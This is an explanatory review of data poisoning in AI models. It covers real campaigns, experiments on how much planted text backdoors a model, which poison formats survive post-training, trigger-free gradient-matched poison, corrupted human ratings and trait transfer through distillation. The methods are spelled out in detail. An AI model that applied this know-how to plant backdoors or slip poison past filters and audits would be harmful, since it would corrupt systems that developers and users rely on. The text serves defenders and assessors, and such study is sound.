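In January 2026 a group of AI industry insiders launched Poison Fountain, a campaign to damage language models by feeding them bad data. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), website owners add links to pages of incorrect or harmful material, and AI companies' crawlers follow the links and collect the material.

It is unclear whether the project works. The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* reports that the 250-document result inspired it. However, those documents all taught the model the same response to the same trigger, and the attack was designed to leave the model's behaviour unchanged when the trigger was absent. Making a model worse in general is a different aim. All the good text on the same subjects would counteract the bad pages, so we can't use the 250-document result to estimate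 how many pages that would take.

The closest thing to a field test is Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' search of FineWeb, which found a single page from the anti-AI sites they followed. FineWeb's last crawl predates Poison Fountain, so the result does not cover that campaign. The study shows that this type of material can pass a real filter, but one page in a corpus of that size is very unlikely to have a measurable effect.

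No published test shows that Poison Fountain has made a production model worse. Its organisers would have trouble finding out whether it has, because poor code from a new model could also come from some other flaw in the data or an unrelated training decision. If the model writes good code, the developer may have filtered out the poison or never collected it.

### Nightshade

Nightshade is a free program for artists who do not want AI companies to train image generators on their work. Ben Zhao's research group at the University of Chicago released it in January 2024. The program slightly changes a picture's pixels so that a person still sees a dog, for example, but a model trained on the picture learns features of a cat. If a developer trains a generator on enough altered pictures with captions about dogs, it draws cats when someone asks for a dog.

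The group tested this by training image generators on altered pictures. Fewer than 100 were enough to corrupt the images that Stable Diffusion XL, a generator with public weights, produced for a chosen word. So few were enough because the altered pictures compete mainly with other pictures of the same subject, which are a tiny part of the training set. These generators produced images from their weights without retrieving anything, so the change must have been in the weights.

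The tests did not involve a company unknowingly collecting altered pictures from the web. In that setting, a developer can look for the alterations and try to undo them. LightShed, a program presented in 2025, detected nearly all Nightshade pictures in its tests and could remove much of the alteration. Artists cannot update pictures that a company has already copied, so each new removal method also works on old downloads.

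Nightshade would still serve a purpose if companies could remove it from their training data, because checking every picture costs money. Its developers say they want to make unlicensed training more expensive so that companies have a reason to pay artists. But nobody has publicly demonstrated that Nightshade has corrupted a commercial image generator.

### Jailbreak text left for future models

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Some people claim to have posted jailbreak text online so that later production models would learn it in training and have a backdoor, meaning that a short cue could trigger the unsafe behaviour.

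Lakera, a company that sells AI security products, lists a case called Basilisk Venom among the striking incidents of 2025. According to Lakera, hidden prompts in code comments on GitHub, a code-sharing site, poisoned a DeepSeek model trained on them.

If the cue works on the model, there are at least three possible explanations besides poisoning. The model may have searched the web and read the text while answering. It may be so easy to jailbreak that an unrelated cue of the same form would work too. Or it may have learned about the jailbreak from articles and discussions that only described it, in which case the training data mattered but the planted copies may not have.

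DeepSeek has published the weights of its R1 model, so outsiders can test some of these explanations. They can run the model without search, try the cue along with similar cues that nobody posted, and repeat the trial on a model whose training ended before the text went online. If the cue works only on the later model, and much better than the similar cues, that would be good evidence that the model learned it in training. The test would not show whether the model learned it from the planted copies or from other people's discussion of them. A vendor's list of incidents is much weaker evidence, and the claim should count as unproven until someone publishes such a test.

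### Why outsiders can seldom show an effect

Three of these cases lack a public demonstration because the developer holds the evidence. Only the developer can search its private corpus for the planted text, and only it has the versions of the model from before and after training on that text. Outsiders have to work with the finished product, and the developer may change the product's search system and instructions from week to week.

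How much outsiders can learn also depends on what was planted. Propaganda is a poor test because the same claims circulate on thousands of other sites. An invented fact like the hot-dog ranking is much better, because if a model stated it with search turned off, after a new training run, it would have to come from the invented page or from something written about it.

An operator who licenses a base model can ask the developer to search the corpus for known campaigns, such as the Pravda domains, and to report how many documents remained after filtering. These audits would not find a backdoor with an unknown trigger, so the lack of proven cases is not by itself a reason for confidence.

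| Case | Placed on purpose to influence a model? | In training data? | Did behaviour change? | Weights or search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Yes, by users who attacked it | Disputed | Tay posted abuse, but how much it learned from users is disputed | Some was direct repetition of the input; the rest is unknown |
| Pravda network | Propaganda on purpose; the aim of reaching models is likely but inferred | Found in Common Crawl; DFRLab's recall test suggests that one open model trained on such content | Chatbots cite the sites and sometimes repeat their claims | Mainly search; no shown effect on a production chatbot through its weights |
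| Poison Fountain | Yes, openly | Not shown | Not shown | No known change to explain |
| Nightshade | Yes, openly | Yes in the developers' tests; unknown for commercial models | Yes in the tests; not shown for commercial models | Weights, in the tests |
| Seeded jailbreak text | Yes, by the account of those who report it | Claimed | Claimed | Not established |

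## Estimating how much poisoned text changes a model

The best evidence on how much poisoned text an attacker needs comes from experiments in which researchers trained small models with and without planted text. The amount of planted text ranged from 250 documents to 0.1% of the corpus, and some of the trends with model size were in opposite directions.

One would expect clean text to dilute poison. If the Velmora clock tower has five faces in ten pages and four in a thousand, a model trained on all of them should learn that it has four. If so, an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the corpus, and doubling the clean text would double the amount of poisoned text needed.

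Backdoors are a likely exception. If the trigger is a string that appears only in the poisoned text, no clean passage trains the model to continue it differently. More clean text may still weaken the backdoor by changing the weights in general, but the number of poisoned examples could matter more than their share of the corpus.

### A fixed share or a fixed number

The earlier experiments assumed a share. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of 0.6 to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, and 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million, were poison. For the backdoor that made the model produce gibberish, they measured success by perplexity, which indicates how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

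$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right).$$

The researchers had a separate, unpoisoned model measure the perplexity of each response, and they counted anything above 100 as gibberish. A perplexity of 100 means the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a pick from 100 equally likely tokens. With the trigger in the prompt, up to 100% of responses were gibberish, even after post-training. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones by this measure. The attack still had a measurable effect when poisoned text made up 0.001% of the corpus, or one million tokens.

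If attackers had to poison 0.1% of the training text, the largest models would be fairly safe. An attacker would need to get 10 billion poisoned tokens into a corpus of 10 trillion, and few outsiders could plant that much.

Souly and colleagues repeated the gibberish attack a year later but fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of size and data, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They repeated each run with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

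Each model continued 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and the attack was scored by how much the trigger raised average perplexity. A rise of 50 counted as noticeable damage to the text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise was above 200 at the end of training for every model size.

The 420,000 tokens in those 250 documents were a tiny share of the largest model's training data:

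$$ \frac{420{,}000}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the data for the 600-million-weight model, which normally trained on 12 billion tokens. Their share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model, and the attack worked equally well. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's data would have required 260 million tokens, over 600 times as many as the attack needed.

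This is good evidence against simple dilution. The runs with half and double the data matter most because they change the amount of clean text while keeping the model the same size. Without these runs, one could suspect that larger models learn faster from few examples, and that this happened to cancel out the dilution.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the required number of poisoned documents is constant. The researchers tried only three doses, so going by the final results alone, the number needed could have grown from just over 100 documents for the smallest model to nearly 250 for the largest. The training curves narrow that range. With 500 documents, models of all sizes learned the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned examples, and the ranges across seeds overlapped. With 250 documents, the curves for different model sizes agreed less closely.

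In a short announcement, Souly and colleagues wrote that 250 documents can produce a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". That is true of the sizes they tested, but their largest model had 13 billion weights, which is small for a commercial model. For a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, an attacker would need 420,000 poisoned tokens if the required number is fixed, and 10 billion, about 24,000 times as many, if the required share is fixed. Assuming a fixed number at that scale means extrapolating to a corpus about 40 times the size of the largest in the experiment, a factor roughly equal to the whole range they tested.

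### How clean text acts on a planted behaviour

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues did their more detailed tests by resuming the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published copies of its weights saved throughout training. They tried to make the model switch from English to German after the trigger, and measured the attack success rate as the share of triggered outputs that switched.

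They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5% and again found that success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also started from three points in training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps, and trained each copy on fully poisoned batches. The backdoor took hold after about four batches in all three cases, so four times as much clean training beforehand gave the model no extra protection.

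Four batches of this model's training contain about 4,100 examples, many more than 250. The comparison isn't quite fair, because poison is less efficient when it arrives in dense batches. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text, and a dense batch uses a thousand examples for a single update. Even so, the number of poisoned examples needed clearly depends on more than the model's size.

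When the researchers continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, the backdoor's success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, and two of the curves crossed, so no single half-life describes the decline. Right after poisoning, the model also sometimes switched language in response to strings that merely resembled the trigger, but further clean training largely stopped this. Poison that appears early in training may therefore end up weaker but harder to notice.

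In the 72 main runs, poisoned text appeared throughout training, so none ended with a long stretch of clean data. Commercial developers often finish pretraining on better-curated data. Hu and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well the poison's effects last through such a phase.

All of this concerns backdoors. When a planted belief has no trigger, clean text on the same subject competes with the poison, so dilution should work better. Graf and colleagues poisoned models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights to recommend one company over its rival. They measured how often each model gave the higher probability to the answer that favoured the promoted company, using 20 held-out questions for each of three pairs of companies, and compared the result with that of a clean model of the same size.

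They set the poison as a share of the corpus. But they trained every model on about 40 tokens per weight, so it is easy to work out the amounts and line up runs in which the amount was nearly equal and the share was not:

| Model size (weights) | Share of corpus | Poisoned tokens, roughly | Shift towards the attacker's company, before post-training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
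| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

A model eleven times larger, trained on a tenth of the share of poisoned text, shifted by about as much. The amount of poison predicts the shift better than its share does, even without a trigger. But similar amounts sometimes produced different shifts. About 600,000 tokens moved the 150-million-weight model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 moved the largest model by only 11.2. The researchers didn't design their runs for this comparison, and three pairs of companies are a small sample. Clean text could still dilute the poison strongly for subjects the corpus covers heavily.

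### What is left after post-training

The effect of poisoning on a finished assistant depends on how much of the planted behaviour remains after post-training. Souly and colleagues did not post-train any of their 72 gibberish models, but they did post-train the Pythia model with the language-switching backdoor. Training on 2,000 German questions with English answers reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero. Those examples directly countered the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted cannot write matching counterexamples.

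Zhang and colleagues trained their models in a more ordinary way, first to imitate good answers and then on pairs of better and worse ones. They called an attack persistent if the finished model still differed measurably from a clean one. By that lenient standard, three of their four attacks persisted at a poisoning rate of 0.1%: the gibberish attack, a backdoor that made the model repeat its confidential instructions, and the belief manipulation.

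The failed attack was a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. After post-training, the trigger still disturbed the 7-billion-weight model's output, but the result was incoherent. The failure may be partly explained by safety training, which teaches refusal, the opposite of what the attacker planted. That can't be the whole explanation, because chat training teaches coherent answers and the gibberish backdoor survived it.

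Graf and colleagues found much less persistence for beliefs. They post-trained their models on clean chat and safety examples, with these results for the largest dose, 0.1% of the corpus:

| Model size (weights) | Shift before post-training | Shift after | Part that remained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
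| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

The percentages in the last column apply only to this dose. At 0.001% of the corpus, the smallest model kept about 60% of its shift and the largest about 21%, although shifts of two points on so few questions may be little more than noise. The format of the poison also made some difference. When the researchers wrote the recommendations as plain text, without question and answer labels, the largest model kept none of its shift.

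Zhang and colleagues report that planted preferences persist, while Graf and colleagues find that they mostly disappear. The dose per claim can't explain the difference, because Zhang and colleagues spread their poison over dozens of comparisons, while Graf and colleagues concentrated each model's poison on a single pair of companies. The likelier cause seems to be that the two teams used different post-training data. If so, how far a planted belief persists depends partly on how the developer post-trains the model, and an assessor can't determine it from the corpus alone.

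### Agents that act on planted text

The strongest persistence so far comes from Hu and colleagues, who poisoned 0.1% of the corpus to make an agent run a harmful command. They tested a rare string as the trigger and, separately, a kind of ordinary text that turns up in the files and requests of the targeted users. These are the shares of test prompts on which the finished agent misbehaved at least once in 32 tries, averaged over three training runs:

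| Model size (weights) | Trigger in ordinary text | Rare planted trigger |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries succeeds greatly raises the reported rate. If every try on every prompt succeeds with the same probability $p$, the share of prompts with at least one success is $1-(1-p)^{32}$. A result of 92.7% then corresponds to $p \approx 8\%$, and 10.5% to $p \approx 0.35\%$. These are lower limits for the average success rate of a single try, which is higher if some prompts set off the behaviour much more readily than others. The rule makes sense for an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly, since one success may be all the attacker wants, but 92.7% is not the chance that a given run goes wrong.

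This backdoor survived clean post-training and became more effective. Its success rate was low right after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the conversation format in which agents receive their tasks. With the ordinary trigger, the success rate for the 4-billion-weight model was 92.0% after it learned to imitate good examples, 91.3% after preference training, and 92.7% after practice on command-line tasks. A tester who examined only the pretrained model could easily have missed the backdoor.

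The form of the poison mattered even more than the size of the model. Documents that stated the planted rule as fact worked far better than mock conversations that demonstrated it. In the largest model, mock conversations achieved 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one. Hu and colleagues suggest that the factual documents give the model something like a belief about what a situation calls for, which clean chat examples overwrite less easily than a habit of response. A filter for conversation transcripts would let the factual documents through.

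The ordinary trigger also worked almost as often on variants that never appeared in the poisoned text. Clean models never ran the harmful command, and poisoned models almost never ran it without the trigger. Standard tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on these tests and the clean ones averaged 58.3%.

### Why larger models look safer in one study and weaker in another

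Hu and colleagues found that agents with more weights were more vulnerable, while Graf and colleagues found that assistants with more weights kept less of what the attacker had planted. The experiments differ in what else changed along with size.

Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, 100 million of which were poisoned. The smallest model had about 167 training tokens per weight and the largest 25. Their comparison isolates the effect of model size for a given corpus, though developers normally give larger models more data. Graf and colleagues scaled the data with the model, so at a fixed share of poison, their largest model was trained on 20 times as much poisoned text and 20 times as much clean text as their smallest.

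The planted behaviours also differ in how often post-training examples relate to them. Chat examples contain many questions and much advice, any of which may push a model towards balanced answers about companies. If larger models learn more from the same chat examples, they should lose more of a planted preference. An agent's training examples probably never contain the attacker's trigger, so a larger model can become a better agent and still keep the planted rule. This would explain both trends, but no experiment has tested it by planting both behaviours in models with the same pretraining and post-training.

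The same differences explain why 250 documents is not a general threshold. By coincidence, the studies include runs with similar amounts of poison, so it is possible to see what about half a million to a million tokens did in each:

| Study | Largest model (weights) | Poison | Planted behaviour | Measure | Result before post-training | Result after |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion | 420,000 tokens in 250 documents | Gibberish after a trigger | Rise in perplexity, with 50 as the mark of success | Above 200 | Not tested |
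| Zhang and colleagues | 7 billion | 1 million tokens | Gibberish after a trigger | Difference from a clean model | No figure comparable with the result after | Still measurable |
| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 520,000 tokens | Preference for one company | Percentage points above a clean model | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents | Harmful agent action after a rare trigger | Prompts with a success in 32 tries | Not yet an agent | 1.4% |

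The last row comes from a single training run, so it is fairer to compare it with the 20.0% that a run with the same seed reached at 0.1% of the corpus than with the three-run average of 10.5%. A run at 0.01%, with 20 times as much poison as the one in the table, reached only 0.8%. On about 1,000 test prompts, 0.8% and 1.4% are around 8 and 14 prompts, so it is probably chance that the run with more poison scored lower. The agents did nothing harmful on the same tasks without the trigger, which suggests that the backdoor was real but weak.

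Gibberish is about the easiest behavior to plant, because the model only has to produce nonsense of any kind when it sees the trigger. To take a harmful action as an agent, it would have to produce an exact command in a format that the poison never showed. An attacker with 250 documents can probably make a model output gibberish on a trigger, at least before post-training. Whether that many documents could plant anything more useful to the attacker is untested at this scale.

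There is therefore no single figure for how much poison is too much. An assessor can reasonably estimate how many tokens of text an outsider could plausibly get into the corpus, then compare that amount with experiments on the behaviour that would do most harm in the planned use. The belief results are relevant to a chatbot that recommends products, and the results from Hu and colleagues are relevant to agents that run commands. The models in both sets of experiments are much smaller than the one under assessment, so the comparison gives an order of magnitude at best.

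### Poison that never contains its trigger

In the experiments described so far, a defender who knew the trigger could have searched the corpus for it. But in *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt when neither appeared in the training data. They wanted dataset owners to be able to prove that somebody had trained a model on their data.

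The method relies on the fact that training responds only to gradients, the directions in which a passage pushes the weights. Suppose that training on the secret pair would push the weights in direction $g_s$. The researchers searched for an unrelated-looking sequence of tokens $x$ whose own push $g(x)$ points the same way, by making

$$\cos\big(g_s,\, g(x)\big) = \frac{g_s \cdot g(x)}{\lVert g_s\rVert\,\lVert g(x)\rVert}$$

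as large as possible. A model that trains on enough such sequences moves roughly as if it had studied the secret itself.

The researchers tested this on models with 135 million to 1.4 billion weights. They calculated the sequences on one trained model, then trained another from scratch, with a different random start, on a corpus that contained them. It was enough for the sequences to make up less than 0.005% of the tokens, which is under 500,000 of the 10 billion tokens the largest model trained on. Scores on standard tests didn't change noticeably.

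Bouaziz and colleagues used a much weaker measure of success than the other studies. They checked whether each token of the secret response was among the 20 that the model rated most likely, out of a vocabulary of 49,136. A token would pass this test by chance about once in 2,500 tries, so a handful of hits is very strong evidence that the model trained on the dataset. With four secrets and five-token responses, the probability of getting as many hits by chance as the 1.4-billion-weight model did was below $10^{-55}$. But a token among the top 20 is often not the one the model writes, so the test can detect a faint trace of the dataset without showing that the secret can make the model give a chosen response.

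An attacker would also have to know the model's architecture and how it splits text into tokens. Outsiders know these details for open models but often not for commercial ones. The result means that defenders can't rule out a backdoor that responds to a suspicious string just because a search of the training data doesn't find that string.

### General damage

An attacker who just wants to make a model worse faces a different calculation, in which the share of poison is the natural quantity. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text with varying shares of gibberish or language-switching examples. They then measured perplexity on clean text. For a poisoned share $\varepsilon$, the relative increase over a matching clean model approximately followed

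$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{poisoned}}}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}.$$

The exponent $a$ determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the amount of poison falls. If $a = 2$, filtering out 90% of the poison avoids 99% of the damage. If $a = 1$, the same filtering avoids 90% of the damage, and if $a = \tfrac12$, it avoids only about 68%.

There is a simple reason to expect $a = 2$. Take a model with a single weight $\theta$, and let its loss (its average prediction error) on clean text be $\tfrac{h}{2}(\theta-\theta_0)^2$, so that clean training ends at $\theta_0$. Poison adds a small pull of strength $\varepsilon g$. The pull moves the weight until the slope of the clean loss balances it, at a distance of about $\varepsilon g/h$ from $\theta_0$. The clean loss there is higher by

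$$\frac{h}{2}\left(\frac{\varepsilon g}{h}\right)^2 = \frac{g^2}{2h}\,\varepsilon^2.$$

A smooth loss curve is flat at its minimum, so a small change in the weights raises the loss very little. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of weights, provided that the losses are smooth and training on clean data has reached a proper minimum.

In their models, however, the fitted exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. At the end of the planned training, both $a$ and $C$ were larger for larger models. Real training must therefore violate some assumption behind the smooth case.

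Halder and colleagues think that rare examples are responsible. In a simplified regression problem, they let the size of the clean examples follow a distribution with a heavy tail, in which the chance of exceeding $t$ falls as $t^{-q}$, and had training clip every example at a limit $\tau$. A higher limit preserves more of what the rare examples teach, but it also lets each poisoned example pull harder. With plenty of clean data for every feature, the damage is roughly

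$$\left(A\,\tau^{-(q-1)} + B\,\varepsilon\,\tau\right)^2,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants. The two terms balance when $\tau$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-1/q}$, which gives $a = 2 - 2/q$. For $q = 2$, that is 1.

If there are only a few clean examples per feature, the exponent is instead $q/(q+2)$, or one half for $q = 2$, because there is too little clean data to dilute the poison. If a feature has only three clean examples, as the clock tower of a small seaside town might, a single poisoned example can overwhelm them, and the poisoned share only determines how many features this happens to. A little poison is a small part of the evidence about a feature with thousands of clean examples, such as a famous tower with a million pages about it.

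The mathematics is exact for the simplified problem. Applying it to language models requires assumptions about how training explores the flat directions of the loss, which the researchers support with some numerical evidence from one model with about 168 million weights. They also used larger shares of poison than the backdoor studies did, and warn that the law may not hold for arbitrarily small shares. Developers can't yet use the law to estimate how much a few thousand poisoned pages in a corpus of trillions of tokens would harm a model.

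## Checking instruction examples and human ratings

Most of the pretraining experiments above kept the post-training data clean. Developers choose this data more carefully than web text, and Hu and colleagues describe it as "usually privately curated and safe". But much of it comes from outside the company, and one post-training example can change a model far more than one web page can.

### Who supplies the data

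An instruction example pairs a request with an answer for the model to imitate. A preference pair consists of a request, two answers and a rater's choice between them. Outsiders can supply either kind:

- Contractors write instruction examples. Souly and colleagues point out that attackers could get hired for this work, and add that the practicality of this route is less well studied than that of web poisoning.
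- Volunteers and academics publish instruction sets. According to Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, one Google model learned from over a thousand open datasets, and the maintainers of another large collection encouraged anyone to contribute.
- Rating workers choose between answers. For a widely used set of preference pairs from the AI company Anthropic, the same worker wrote the prompt and ranked the answers.
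- Other language models write examples, which costs less than paying people.

These routes are harder to use than a comment box, because an attacker has to get hired or get a developer to adopt a dataset, but each example has more influence. Souly and colleagues' pretraining attack failed with 100 documents averaging 1,680 tokens each. They planted a backdoor with fewer than 100 short questions and answers during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a small dataset). The comparison is rough because the planted behaviours differed.

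### Number and share in fine-tuning

In their main fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Each training set contained harmless instructions with ordinary answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer. The last two groups were always the same size. They shuffled the examples, trained on each set once, and used another model to measure how often the trained model complied with triggered requests.

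Total size ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and made little difference. For $k$ poisoned examples in a set of $n$, the researchers fitted the curve

$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}}.$$

By this formula, a success rate of 80% requires about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The formula only summarizes these runs, and the researchers warn that small changes to the data can produce a different formula.

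They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. A backdoor that switched answers to German needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time at all three dataset sizes. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

The extra clean data consisted of harmless instructions unrelated to the backdoor, so the experiment didn't test whether honest kettle reviews would dilute a planted preference for one kettle.

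The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also varies with the training settings and the planted behaviour. When Souly and colleagues raised GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate sixteenfold, the number needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs that taught a 4-billion-weight agent to make hidden calls to outside tools. The attack never reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. This confirms that the share of poisoned data matters little, but the threshold is roughly ten times higher than for making a model switch to German.

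An attack's success can depend heavily on which examples are poisoned. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) kept the model, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples the same, and changed only which examples from a common pool carried the poison. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Most experiments choose these examples at random, so they may understate what a careful attacker can do.

### Correct answers and larger models

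Wan and colleagues' earlier experiment is still the clearest evidence that checking answers for accuracy does not stop poisoning. They wanted a model to judge any text that mentioned a certain name as positive. They added 100 poisoned examples to five of ten datasets, trained models of 770 million to 11 billion weights on all ten, and tested the models on negative texts from 13 other tasks. When the poisoned examples had false labels, a model misjudged 92.8% of the test texts. When all the labels were correct, it still misjudged 55.6%, and 400 such examples raised this to 77.6%. For the correctly labeled examples, they chose texts that were barely positive and mentioned the name often, so a reviewer who checked each label would have approved them all.

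Larger models were easier to poison in this experiment. But when Wan and colleagues tried to make models fail at every kind of task, the largest lost 25.0 points of accuracy and the smallest lost 36.9. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues trained each of 24 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on 5,000 examples, at most 2% of them harmful, and measured how much its behaviour worsened. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, but the Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, so an operator can't assume that every large model is easier to poison. The evidence on backdoors was inconclusive. On the effect of size, this study is better evidence than that of Wan and colleagues, who compared only three sizes.

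Bowen and colleagues also found that OpenAI's automatic moderation system disabled versions of GPT-4o that they had trained on harmful answers. It allowed a version that had acquired a strong political bias from training on slanted news commentary.

### Ratings and the reward model

Ratings often reach the assistant indirectly. The developer first trains a reward model, a separate model that gives an answer $y$ to a request $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, training lowers

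$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The preferred answer's score therefore rises relative to the other's. In a second stage, the assistant writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest worker who adds a trigger to harmful prompts and prefers the more harmful answer. Poisoning 212 pairs, or 0.5% of the data, was enough to reduce how often a reward model with 7 billion weights preferred the safer answer in triggered test pairs, from 73.3% to 42.5%. Its accuracy without the trigger did not fall.

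A worker had to poison about 5% of the pairs, or roughly 2,100, to change the assistant's behavior. Rando and Tramèr measured this by having a clean reward model score the assistant's answers to 224 prompts with and without the trigger. The reward model limits the attack's effect because the worker cannot write or rate the answers in the second stage. The assistant has to produce a harmful answer before the corrupted score can reinforce it, and it has few chances to do so when few prompts are poisoned. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that the method is robust to bad ratings because honest raters disagree so often.

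They suggest that the share of poisoned data mattered more than the number of poisoned examples in this experiment. The attack worked less well after two passes through data with 3% poison than after one pass with 5%, although the two passes included more poisoned prompts in total. But the second pass repeated the same prompts, and the reward model used in those two passes had been trained on fewer poisoned pairs. They never varied the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned pairs fixed, so it is still unclear whether the share or the number matters more when ratings are poisoned.

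Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO), which removes the buffer the reward model provides. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, compared both methods and counted harmful answers to triggered requests by hand. Poisoning 2% of the pairs gave 100% success with DPO, while poisoning even 5% had almost no effect by itself with a reward model. This seems to contradict Rando and Tramèr's result. Their main runs also included the poisoned pairs in the earlier instruction stage, which may explain part of the difference. But they report that the attack works without this, so different models or settings may explain the rest.

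Sanderson and colleagues' main finding is that a little poison in the preference data can bring back a backdoor from the instruction examples that clean preference training had seemed to remove. They first poisoned 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%), and the backdoor worked on over 90% of triggered requests. Clean preference training then brought success close to zero, so a tester would have concluded that the backdoor was gone. In their smallest model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs together gave 100% success, while poisoning 1.5% of the pairs alone gave 92.8%.

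The researchers describe these as equal budgets, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. If they used the whole preference set that Rando and Tramèr used, the combined attack took about 450 poisoned examples and the attack on ratings alone took about 640, so splitting the poison took fewer examples than their comparison implies. Poisoning one stage strengthened the attack on the other when both used the same trigger, as they would if one person contributed to both stages.

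Some attacks remain hard under DPO. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the preference pairs. After training, two models ranked the attacker's answer higher in at least 98.7% of those pairs, but often didn't produce such answers to new prompts. DPO trains a model to make one answer more likely relative to another, which can happen while both remain unlikely.

Training on tasks with checkable results requires no ratings, so a dishonest rater can't influence it, though someone still has to write the tasks and the checks.

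### Examples written by another model

Data written by a model can carry a trait that nobody could find by reading the data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes the original experiment on this effect, known as subliminal learning, by Cloud and colleagues. They instructed a "teacher" model to prefer owls, for example, and had it write unrelated text, such as number sequences. A "student" model trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too.

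Cloud and colleagues found it when teacher and student came from the same base model, and a simplified calculation shows why. Let both start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's trait be a small change $\Delta$. For some unrelated prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

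$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's trait, and usually moves it closer. The argument fails if the two models started from different weights, because the same $\Delta$ could then have a different effect on the student.

Researchers disagree about whether the two models must share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must, unless training on similar data gives both the necessary internal structures anyway. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that did not share starting weights, pretraining corpus, size or architecture. The second paper's evidence carries more weight because it comes from direct tests, while the first paper's argument already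 allows an exception. Using a different base model can lower the risk, but developers should not rely on it.

The effect extends beyond animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned an arbitrary numerical rule from 50,000 examples and then wrote unrelated text. After training on that text, the student made predictions that explained 38% of the variation in the rule's results, against 92% for the teacher. Backdoors also passed from teachers to students. An attacker could therefore spread a backdoor by publishing an innocent-looking instruction set written by a backdoored model, although these experiments used teachers and students built from the same base model.

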